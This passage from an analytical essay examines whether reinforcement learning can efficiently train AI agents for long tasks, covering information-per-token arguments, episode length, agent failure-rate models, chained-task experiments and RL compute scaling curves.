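Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a different argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares how many bits of information a model can learn from each token in pre-training and in RL.

In pre-training, a model learns by predicting each token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most 16 bits or so per token. This limit falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. Text becomes more predictable as training continues, and Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of training. As a rough check, he divides his estimate of GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by about 10^13 training tokens and also gets about 3 bits per token.

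A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit, however long the episode is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for early reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the shorter episodes and 3 million times as much as the longer ones. RL also uses chips less efficiently, because it has to generate tokens one at a time, while pre-training processes existing text.

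An episode provides the full bit only if the model has an even chance of passing. If it passes with probability *p*, the expected information is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits per token, at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 × 10^−6 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4.7 × 10^−7 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8 × 10^−8 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 × 10^−8 |

Short tasks can also give little information per token if the model nearly always passes them. A 10,000-token exercise that the model passes 99% of the time gives only about eight times as much information per token as a million-token project that it passes half the time, although the exercise is 100 times shorter. Ord points out that this could hold back developers who want success rates above 99%, if reaching them means training the model on tasks it can already do.

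Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects each tenfold improvement in a model's success rate to take roughly the same compute. If so, a model that starts by succeeding once in 100,000 attempts spends most of its training at success rates where it learns almost nothing from each attempt. He suggests making the tasks harder as the model improves, so that its success rate stays near one half. This happens automatically when a program plays games against itself, because its opponent is always about as good as it is.

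Patel originally thought that a pass/fail reward gave the model more information than the correct answer would when the success rate was above 50%. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site corrected him. On average, the correct answer is always at least as informative. For example, if a model gives three possible answers chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning the correct answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether the first answer was correct provides 1 bit.

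A developer who runs 100,000 pass/fail episodes of a million tokens each gets at most 100,000 bits of information, or 12.5 kilobytes. The same number of tokens in pre-training could provide 37.5 gigabytes. Whether 12.5 kilobytes is enough depends on how much the model still has to learn. Cotra took the size of the human genome, 750 megabytes, as a hint of that amount. Learning that much would require at least 6 billion pass/fail episodes. Learning to check a database layout before building on it takes far less information.

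Multiplying Ord's ratio by the extra compute that noise requires would partly double-count, because both arguments partly describe the same shortage of information, in which a single number has to serve as feedback on thousands of actions. If that shortage stays constant, it multiplies the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the improvement from each doubling of compute. Each doubling would bring less improvement if episodes grew longer during training. Ord separately argues from developers' published training curves that RL improves slowly as compute increases, although others dispute how slowly.

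### Getting more out of each episode

A developer can give partial credit. If the clinic's booking system has 20 acceptance tests and the model learns the result of each, an episode could provide up to 20 bits. If the model learns only how many passed, the limit is about 4.4 bits. Ord accepts that partial credit could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a detailed score. Even 20 bits spread over a million tokens is 150,000 times less information per token than pre-training provides.

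Another option is to use learned value estimates, which predict success from intermediate points in an episode and let the model learn from part of it. These estimates come from earlier rewards, so they add no outside information, but they can make better use of those rewards. Game-playing systems rely on them heavily, but they have been hard to train for language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post on Ord's and Patel's arguments, reports that developers have tried them and got better results from simpler methods.

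Feedback on individual steps adds information. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained to judge solutions to maths problems. At every amount of data tested, models trained on verdicts for each step outperformed those trained on verdicts for whole solutions. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, step-level feedback and credit assignment have become the field's central technical problem because final rewards get sparser and noisier as tasks get longer.

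Theory gives some idea of how much this feedback helps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) found that when a model learns from existing data, learning from final outcomes instead requires more data by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon, provided the data covers the relevant actions well enough. That factor could grow with the square or cube of the horizon, for example, but not exponentially. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives a gap that grows as n/ln(n) for certain chains of *n* steps and reports a measured gap of 6.7 times on 20-step chains. If the same formula held at 1,000 steps, the gap would be about 145 times, which is substantial but far smaller than Ord's ratios.

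Step-level feedback can also be misleading if the developer infers it from only a few attempts. In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that compare actions taken from the same situation. They found that a rare action that happened to precede a success could get far too much credit, and that training became unstable in its later stages. Their solution gives less weight to actions with few examples.

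A more fundamental reply to Ord is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in pre-training concerns details such as the exact wording of a casual comment online, while a reward indicates whether the model completed the task. Ord acknowledges this, and Patel says much the same. The blog post adds that RL often takes a model from barely doing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and that ten updates are sometimes enough for a large gain.

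The blog post also compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token. Imitation gives feedback on every token, so it would work much better than RL if bits per token were what mattered. The post says it works less well in practice, but calls itself speculative and gives no measurements for this claim. If the claim is right, Ord's ratio is a poor guide to how much a model gains from a given amount of compute.

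The post agrees with Patel that RL works this well only when the pre-trained model can already almost do the task. Developers therefore often train the model on examples that resemble the target behaviour before they begin RL. So the cost of long-horizon RL again depends on how much the model can learn by other means.

Ord explains RL's success by arguing that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model improves. RL can make a model excellent at the tasks it practises without helping much elsewhere. For example, DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, a developer can't train a model on a few kinds of long project and expect it to manage all the others. Transformative AI would then need either long-horizon training across a wide range of work or broad skills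 from another source.

### Waiting for the episode to finish

A developer can reduce noise and collect more information by buying chips and running more episodes at once, but each episode still takes just as long. Patel raised this problem in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). Two Anthropic researchers had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI agents would be able to do a person's taxes, working through emails, receipts and websites. Patel replied that an agent would have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job properly. He added that processing images and video would make those hours more expensive, and that developers had no large collection of recorded computer use to pre-train on.

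He gave even odds that an agent would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and noted that he was not an AI researcher. METR found that task time horizons are much shorter for visual computer use than for software, which fits his view that computer use is harder but doesn't show that slow episodes are the reason.

The problem gets worse as projects get longer. Ord cites Steve Newman's remark that a model practising month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, and the developer waits for each batch of episodes to finish before updating the model and starting the next batch. Ignoring the time the updates take, the developer could make the following numbers of updates.

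| Time per episode | Sequential updates in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12,960 |
| 1 hour | 2,160 |
| 10 hours | 216 |
| 1 week | 12 |
| 30 days | 3 |

These times are how long the model takes, not how long a person would take. At 100 tokens a second, a million-token episode takes about 2.8 hours, plus any time spent waiting for tools. Without that waiting, there is time for about 780 updates in 90 days.

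Training on ten-hour episodes is therefore slow, but not obviously too slow. If RL can produce large gains within a few hundred updates, 216 updates may be enough for a model that already has most of the necessary skills. A model that has to discover how to do the work would probably need more.

Running a thousand copies in parallel would complete 216,000 ten-hour episodes in the same 90 days, and the extra episodes per update would greatly reduce the noise. In the analysis by Hilton and colleagues, a larger batch can exactly offset the extra variance from a longer horizon, so the developer can use more machines instead of more time. But the model would still be updated only 216 times. If it discovers a useful strategy in one round, it can't build on it until the next. Very large batches also have diminishing returns, and Hilton and colleagues found that the useful batch size is smallest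 at the start of training.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait between batches by starting new episodes continuously and updating the model whenever some of them finish. This keeps the machines busy and allows an update every ten minutes even if each episode takes ten hours. But the model then goes through 60 updates during each episode, so the reward reflects the choices of an outdated version. The 2026 blog post reports that RL on language models is very sensitive to this, unlike older RL on video games, and can stall or collapse when the data is even moderately out of date. Developers can reweight old episodes to correct for the difference, but that adds noise. They also still have to wait ten hours to find out how a change in the model's early decisions affects the final result.

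Cutting an episode into pieces shortens the time between updates, which then depends on the length of each piece. In their Dota 2 experiments, Hilton and colleagues trained on pieces of 512 steps and used learned value estimates to account for the rest of the game. This approach is difficult to apply to language models because good value estimates are hard to train for them.

In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI systems could also learn more from each update. People often judge for themselves whether something went well and then learn a lot from a single experience. AI systems are worse at both, but Greenblatt sees the differences as ones of degree and says the systems are improving. A model that could reliably check its own work would get feedback long before the end of a project.

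Faster chips help if the model spends most of an episode writing tokens, but not if it spends the time waiting for customers to reply or for a laboratory experiment to finish. A developer who began training on month-long projects of that kind in October 2026 could complete 38 rounds by the end of 2029. To get many more, the developer would have to use shorter pieces of the work, a simulation that runs faster than real life, or records of projects people have already finished.

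## Experiments on training short and performing long

A developer who can't wait weeks for each episode could train a model on short tasks and rely on it to handle long ones. Whether this works depends on why models fail at long tasks. Better short-task skills are enough if a long task is just many short ones in a row. But if long tasks also require skills that short tasks never exercise, such as tracing a fault back to a decision made hours earlier, some of the training has to teach those skills. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by varying task length in training, testing, or both.

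### How small errors add up

If a single mistake ruins a task and each step goes right independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability p^n. The length that a model completes half the time is then

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model is equally accurate at every step and its mistakes are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing a task without a mistake when the task is about 69 steps long at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Once mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length.

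*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score but lets a model manage tasks ten times as long. The formula also provides the simplest argument for short-horizon RL, which is that exercises with quick feedback can raise step accuracy and so let the model complete longer tasks without any long episodes in training.

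However, the formula ignores recovery from mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it can manage 693 steps instead of 69. The formula also ignores that one mistake may make the next more likely, which would shorten the tasks the model can manage.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

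In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. He measured a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it, and assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time. Under this assumption, the chance of success decays exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life.

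Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. He considered the match close enough given the noise. His curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he had not compared them formally. He also warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work, since every task was scored automatically and none involved other agents.

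People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the human data mixes people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

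In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis of METR's data that uses the curve

success at length t = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout but about the same *k*.

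The choice of curve greatly affects estimates away from the 50% mark. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete nine-minute tasks 99% of the time and forty-hour tasks 6% of the time. With a falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6), it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute, but it would complete 20% of the forty-hour ones. METR's curve fits slightly better than either and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the falling-rate curve does. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are very uncertain.

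A failure rate that falls as a task goes on would be encouraging for short-horizon training, because it would suggest that an agent that gets through the early part of a task can usually finish it. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't learn how the failure rate changes during a task from METR's curves, which compare tasks of different lengths. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, so the curves also reflect differences in difficulty.

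Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop after the first hour, although it is constant within each task. This is because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks when they are one hour long, and its remaining successes come from the easy ones.

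Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish between these explanations. An agent with a 50% success rate might pass every task half the time, or it might always pass half the tasks and never pass the rest. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of similar length therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

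Once Zhao allows for this, the evidence for a falling rate disappears. For the five frontier models in METR's first data release, his estimates reject a steady or falling average failure rate, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that agents' problems build up as they work, or only that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. To tell which, researchers have to vary the length of the same task.

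### Errors that lead to more errors

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how agents' success declines as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs. A constant chance of failure per step best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. How fast success declined depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model.

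Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which length was nearly the only difficulty. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge, and it didn't have to plan because it was given the word to look up at each turn.

The experiments tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task continued, so the decline was not just an accumulation of independent errors.

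Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to find out why its accuracy fell over a long task. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which shows that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. A likely cause of self-conditioning is pre-training, which teaches a model to continue text in the style of what came before, including its mistakes.

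Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, trained with RL to reason first, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL rewards correct results instead of plausible continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Deleting the history also helped the ordinary models, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

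When the model had to add up many words in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when answering directly, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, managed over 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy. RL on problems with checkable answers may have contributed to these longer runs, but the reasoning models also had far more room to write down intermediate totals. Ordinary models improved too when they could write out their steps, so part of the difference comes from how a model answers rather than what it learned in training.

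### Training on chains of short problems

Researchers have checked whether short practice is enough by training models on problems of one length and testing them on another. *h1* joined grade-school maths problems into chains, so that each answer became a number in the next problem. For example, a babysitter's earnings help to set the price of a wallet. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, got a reward only for the final answer. The table shows the percentage of chains solved after each of four kinds of training, all using equal compute.

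| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Random mix of 1 to 5 | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of 5 only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradual increase from 1 to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems improved the model's performance on single problems but on little else. It solved 86.8% of single problems, so it would have solved about 75% of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved 37%. *h1* attributes the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

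Training only on the longest chains failed too. The original model solved only 3.6% of them, so it rarely earned a reward to learn from. Lengthening the chains gradually avoided this problem, because training at each stage raised the success rate on the next. For example, training on chains of up to three problems raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6% before the model had trained on any chains of four.

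Some of the skill carried over to chains longer than those used in training. The final model solved 3.5% of six-problem chains and 2.2% of eight-problem chains, which are low rates, but the original model solved none. The success rate on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on single problems. The success rate on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but the rate on geometry problems fell slightly.

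*R-HORIZON* (2025) found similar results with a larger model and harder problems. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on single maths problems or on chains of two or four, then tested it on chains of up to eight.

| Training | One MATH500 problem | Chain of 8 | One AIME 2024 problem | Chain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 93.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 16.4 |
| Single problems | 95.6 | 8.4 | 57.9 | 16.7 |
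| Chains of 2 | 95.4 | 21.4 | 65.4 | 34.1 |
| Chains of 4 | 94.6 | 50.6 | 62.9 | 34.8 |

After training on single problems, the model solved 95.6% of individual MATH500 problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 70% of chains of eight problems, but it solved 8.4%. Training on chains of four raised this to 50.6%, even though the test chains were twice as long as any in that training. Longer chains use more tokens per attempt, so extra compute may explain some of the gain. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because single-problem training lowered the score on chains of eight.

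In *R-HORIZON*, training on a random mix of lengths worked about as well as training on chains of four, but in *h1* it left the model worse than no training. The *h1* result for mixed training therefore seems specific to its set-up rather than a general rule. In both experiments, training on isolated problems hardly helped with chains, and training on short chains helped with longer ones.

This fits both the view that models need a little training at greater length and the view that a little is enough. *h1* found that a developer can use fewer long examples and more short ones without losing accuracy, but that this takes more total compute. All of this training is still short-horizon RL, because even the longest chain fits in a single response and the reward arrives within minutes. The experiments show that skills can carry over to tasks about twice as long, which leaves open whether ten-minute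 exercises can prepare a model for forty-hour projects.

### Training agents on many-turn tasks

In agent tasks, unlike maths chains, the environment responds to what the model does. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained agents with RL on tasks that take many turns, then compared them with the same models before RL to see which individual decisions had improved. The tasks included programming with repeated tests, calling software tools, querying databases, and FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a grid safely.

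One experiment compared Qwen3-4B before and after RL by placing both versions in identical situations and scoring 16 possible next actions from each. The score was the exact value of the move in FrozenLake and the share of tests that the code passed in programming. The trained version did better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming situations. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10.

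The benefit of training appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the decision, the trained version chose better in about two-thirds of cases in both tasks. It then finished 51.3% of FrozenLake games, up from 38.6% before training, and 38.5% of programming tasks, up from 22.9%. It also made better decisions late in an episode than early. When few turns were available, its advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

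RL on whole episodes reduced how often a mistake made the task fail, but it didn't raise *p* in the compounding formula. Training only on isolated steps might have raised *p* without teaching the model to recover from mistakes. But the comparison was with an untrained model, not with one trained on short exercises using the same amount of compute. Some short exercises could also teach recovery, such as debugging a broken function, which takes ten minutes and consists almost entirely of finding and fixing mistakes.

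Mistakes also make tasks longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An agent with better basic skills would finish the same task in fewer turns, so short-horizon training can reduce how much long-horizon work an agent faces.

Researchers who train agents on long tasks have mostly avoided starting with full-length episodes. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) begins with short interactions and allows more turns as the agent improves. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a large fixed number of turns made training unstable. *Elastic Horizon* also found that extra turns stopped helping beyond a point that depended on the task, so it adjusts the limit based on the agent's recent attempts. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts the agent near the end of a successful run, where little remains to do, and then moves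 the starting point earlier.

*KLong*, which trains on tasks that take several hours, reports clear gains over strong baselines on very long tasks and some improvement on other coding work. It is less clear how widely such gains spread. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most researchers test their agents on tasks much like those they trained on.

### From small models to frontier training

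Small models let researchers repeat an experiment under several kinds of training, and synthetic tasks let them vary a task's length while keeping everything else fixed. *h1* used both to show that success on single problems doesn't guarantee success on chains of them. The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to a frontier model, because some of these weaknesses shrink as models get larger.

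In Sinha and colleagues' task, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though smaller ones were already almost perfect on a single turn. In *R-HORIZON*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.6% on single MATH500 problems and zero on chains of 16, while a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell by 34 percentage points less. A frontier model may therefore need less training on chained tasks than the small models did, or none.

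Scale had still not removed the problem by 2025. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 92.3% on single problems but 29.2% on chains of five, where independent errors would have given about 67%. On the 2024 AIME, the same model scored 93.7% on single problems and 69.2% on chains of five, close to the 72% that independent errors predict. The two exams have the same format and the model's single-problem scores were nearly equal, so its score on short problems predicted little about how well it would chain them. These figures don't show how newer, much stronger models would do.

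Synthetic tasks also leave out much of what long projects involve. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their running-total task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The task supplies the plan, has one right answer and never requires the model to choose between reasonable designs. If short-horizon training mainly fails to teach models to judge such choices, this task wouldn't reveal it.

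A more direct test would train two copies of one large model with equal compute, one on ten-minute tasks and the other on ten-hour tasks, then compare them on projects longer than ten hours. The experiments described here used tasks far shorter than these.

### Shortening the horizon inside a long task

A developer can also keep the task long but shorten the distance over which the learning algorithm has to connect actions with results. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated robots. The four tasks were moving a set of cubes into place, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The algorithms learned only from recorded behaviour, an approach called offline RL.

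Park and colleagues increased the recordings from the usual 1 million steps to 1 billion. They also removed other obstacles, such as having to interpret camera images. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at the cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as data increased. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, did better on some tasks but didn't master them. Changing learning rates, batch sizes and network designs didn't help much.

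Park and colleagues attributed the failure partly to how most of these methods estimate the value of a situation. The algorithm bases each estimate on its own estimate for the next step, which depends on the estimate for the step after that, so errors accumulate along the chain. To isolate this effect, they built a simple combination lock in which the agent had to learn the right choice between two actions at each of up to 4,096 positions. An algorithm that estimated values from 64 steps ahead made much smaller errors than one that looked a single step ahead. At 4,096 positions, the 64-step algorithm needs only 64 links in the chain of estimates instead of 4,096.

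The same change improved results on many of the robot tasks, with the same network size and data. A different change, using one network to choose an intermediate goal and another to choose the movements to reach it, helped with the cubes. SHARSA, which combined both changes, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them.

These results support short training horizons more than short training tasks, because the recordings still contained long stretches of behaviour and the robots had to do the whole job. The problem of accumulated errors also doesn't carry over directly to language models, which are commonly trained by comparing several complete attempts. That method uses no chain of estimates, so it avoids accumulated errors but suffers from noise.

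Shortening the horizon can also discard information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when an algorithm learns only from fixed-length segments, good and bad strategies can look identical, even with unlimited data. The clinic's bad database layout is an example, since a one-day segment can't contain both the choice of layout and the trouble it causes three days later.

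### Splitting a project into short shifts

Ord asks why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. But if someone checks the work on Monday evening, the agent can redo anything that failed before starting Tuesday's work.

Checking each piece of a long task can greatly raise a model's chance of completing it correctly. Suppose the booking system consists of forty one-hour pieces and a model gets each piece right half the time. Without checks, its chance of getting them all right is about one in a trillion. If a perfect check follows each piece and the model redoes any piece that fails, it needs an average of 80 attempts to complete all forty. If the checks miss one faulty piece in twenty, the finished system is free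 of faults only about 14% of the time.

The decomposition argument for short-horizon training is that if people could finish a project in short shifts, with each worker reading the notes, doing a piece and briefing the next, then a model that can do one shift can do the whole project without ever practising anything longer. *The Horizon Gap* points out that the software around a model can already keep it working on a long task with a short context window by summarising earlier work. Scott Alexander's remark about short stays at AI labs is a version of the same argument.

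Somebody still has to divide the project well, and the effects of a poor division may appear only near the end. *HiMAC* (2026) trains a planner along with an executor that carries out the plan. Such a planner still needs feedback from distant results, but it makes perhaps a few dozen decisions in a project instead of thousands, which reduces the long-horizon part of the training. Park and colleagues gained a similar benefit from intermediate goals.

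Whether handing work to a new agent helps or hurts is also disputed. The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that splitting a long plan among agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because failure rates are highest at the start of a task and every new agent begins there. This assumes that failure rates fall as an agent works, which Zhao questions. If they only appear to fall because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, a new agent doesn't face a higher risk of failure at the start. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, clearing the history helped models that would otherwise have copied their own mistakes.

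A more serious objection is that some work depends on understanding that builds up over weeks and doesn't fit into notes. An engineer who has spent a month on the clinic's system knows which parts are fragile, why an obvious simplification failed, and what the receptionists mean when they call a slot "free". These facts depend on each other, and whoever writes the notes has to guess which ones the next worker will need. If a newcomer needs six hours to understand the project, an eight-hour shift leaves two hours for progress. Once the project has grown enough to take eight hours to understand, the shifts produce nothing.

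AI models have some advantages over human newcomers here. They can read hundreds of pages in minutes, and a developer can keep every message and failed attempt instead of a short summary. This helps if the difficulty is the time it takes to read, but it helps less if the model can hold all the facts and still fail to see how they fit together the way an experienced engineer would.

Much valuable work may also divide well enough into short tasks. Many experiments in AI research have a clear question, a code base and a measurable result, so one worker can take over from another fairly easily. If automating such work speeds up AI development as much as Cotra came to expect in 2022, short-horizon training could matter a great deal before any model can replace an engineer who has been in the job for a month. The remaining difficulty would be in the parts of research that are harder to divide,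 such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

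## Measured returns to scaling reinforcement learning

Whether short-horizon RL could lead to transformative AI depends partly on how much a model improves as developers use more compute for this training. Researchers have measured this in open experiments on fairly small models. For frontier models, the public evidence is mostly a handful of charts that developers released with few details.

### An S-shaped curve

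Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 updates the model attempted each of these 16 times. Its pass rate rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. They fitted this pattern with the formula

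R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the RL compute spent so far and R_0 is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B is the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times when B is 1 and nine times when B is 2.

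Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. It reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 15,000 and 59.5% after 45,000. The first tripling takes an additional 10,000 GPU-hours and adds 16 points, while the second takes an additional 30,000 and adds 3.5.

The training method affects both a model's performance ceiling and how fast the model approaches it. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision. Three repeats of their best recipe, ScaleRL, put the margin of error at about 0.02, so the gain was too large to be noise. Most of the other choices they tested mainly changed the speed. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. For example, small batches of problems gave faster progress at first, but large batches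 overtook them.

In another experiment from the same paper, the limit on the model's output was raised from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, which lengthened the episodes. The model improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling, and with enough compute it did better than with the shorter limit. Longer episodes can therefore be worth the extra compute, at least at this scale.

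The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues used the same recipe on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. A curve that levels off therefore shows that RL on those problems has stopped helping that model, but a developer can still start again with a bigger model or new problems.

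### How far ahead the curves predict

A fitted curve is useful to a forecaster only if it predicts results beyond the data it was fitted to. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

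*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions on other kinds of work too. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on those plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the scores from the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Predictions were highly reliable in mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but less reliable in coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training.

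They compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one,

R(C) = R_0 + b·log(C / C_ref)

in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. (C_ref is a reference amount of compute.) The two laws were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 updates, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic scale. They diverged only afterwards. The model trained on mathematics alone kept closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off on several tests. A developer who sees a straight line so far therefore can't tell from the fit how soon it will bend. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported a straight line of this kind for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

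Neither study tested a prediction over more than about a threefold increase in compute. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor, o1, so a single generation of frontier models can go well beyond the tested range. The curves help developers choose between training methods, but they are weak evidence about what RL will achieve by 2030.

Cheng and colleagues also found that gains in mathematics didn't reliably carry over to other work. They trained one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems as the first Qwen model, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. The short-horizon route relies on skills transferring to other work, and in this case the transfer depended on the model as well as the training data.

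### Does RL add abilities?

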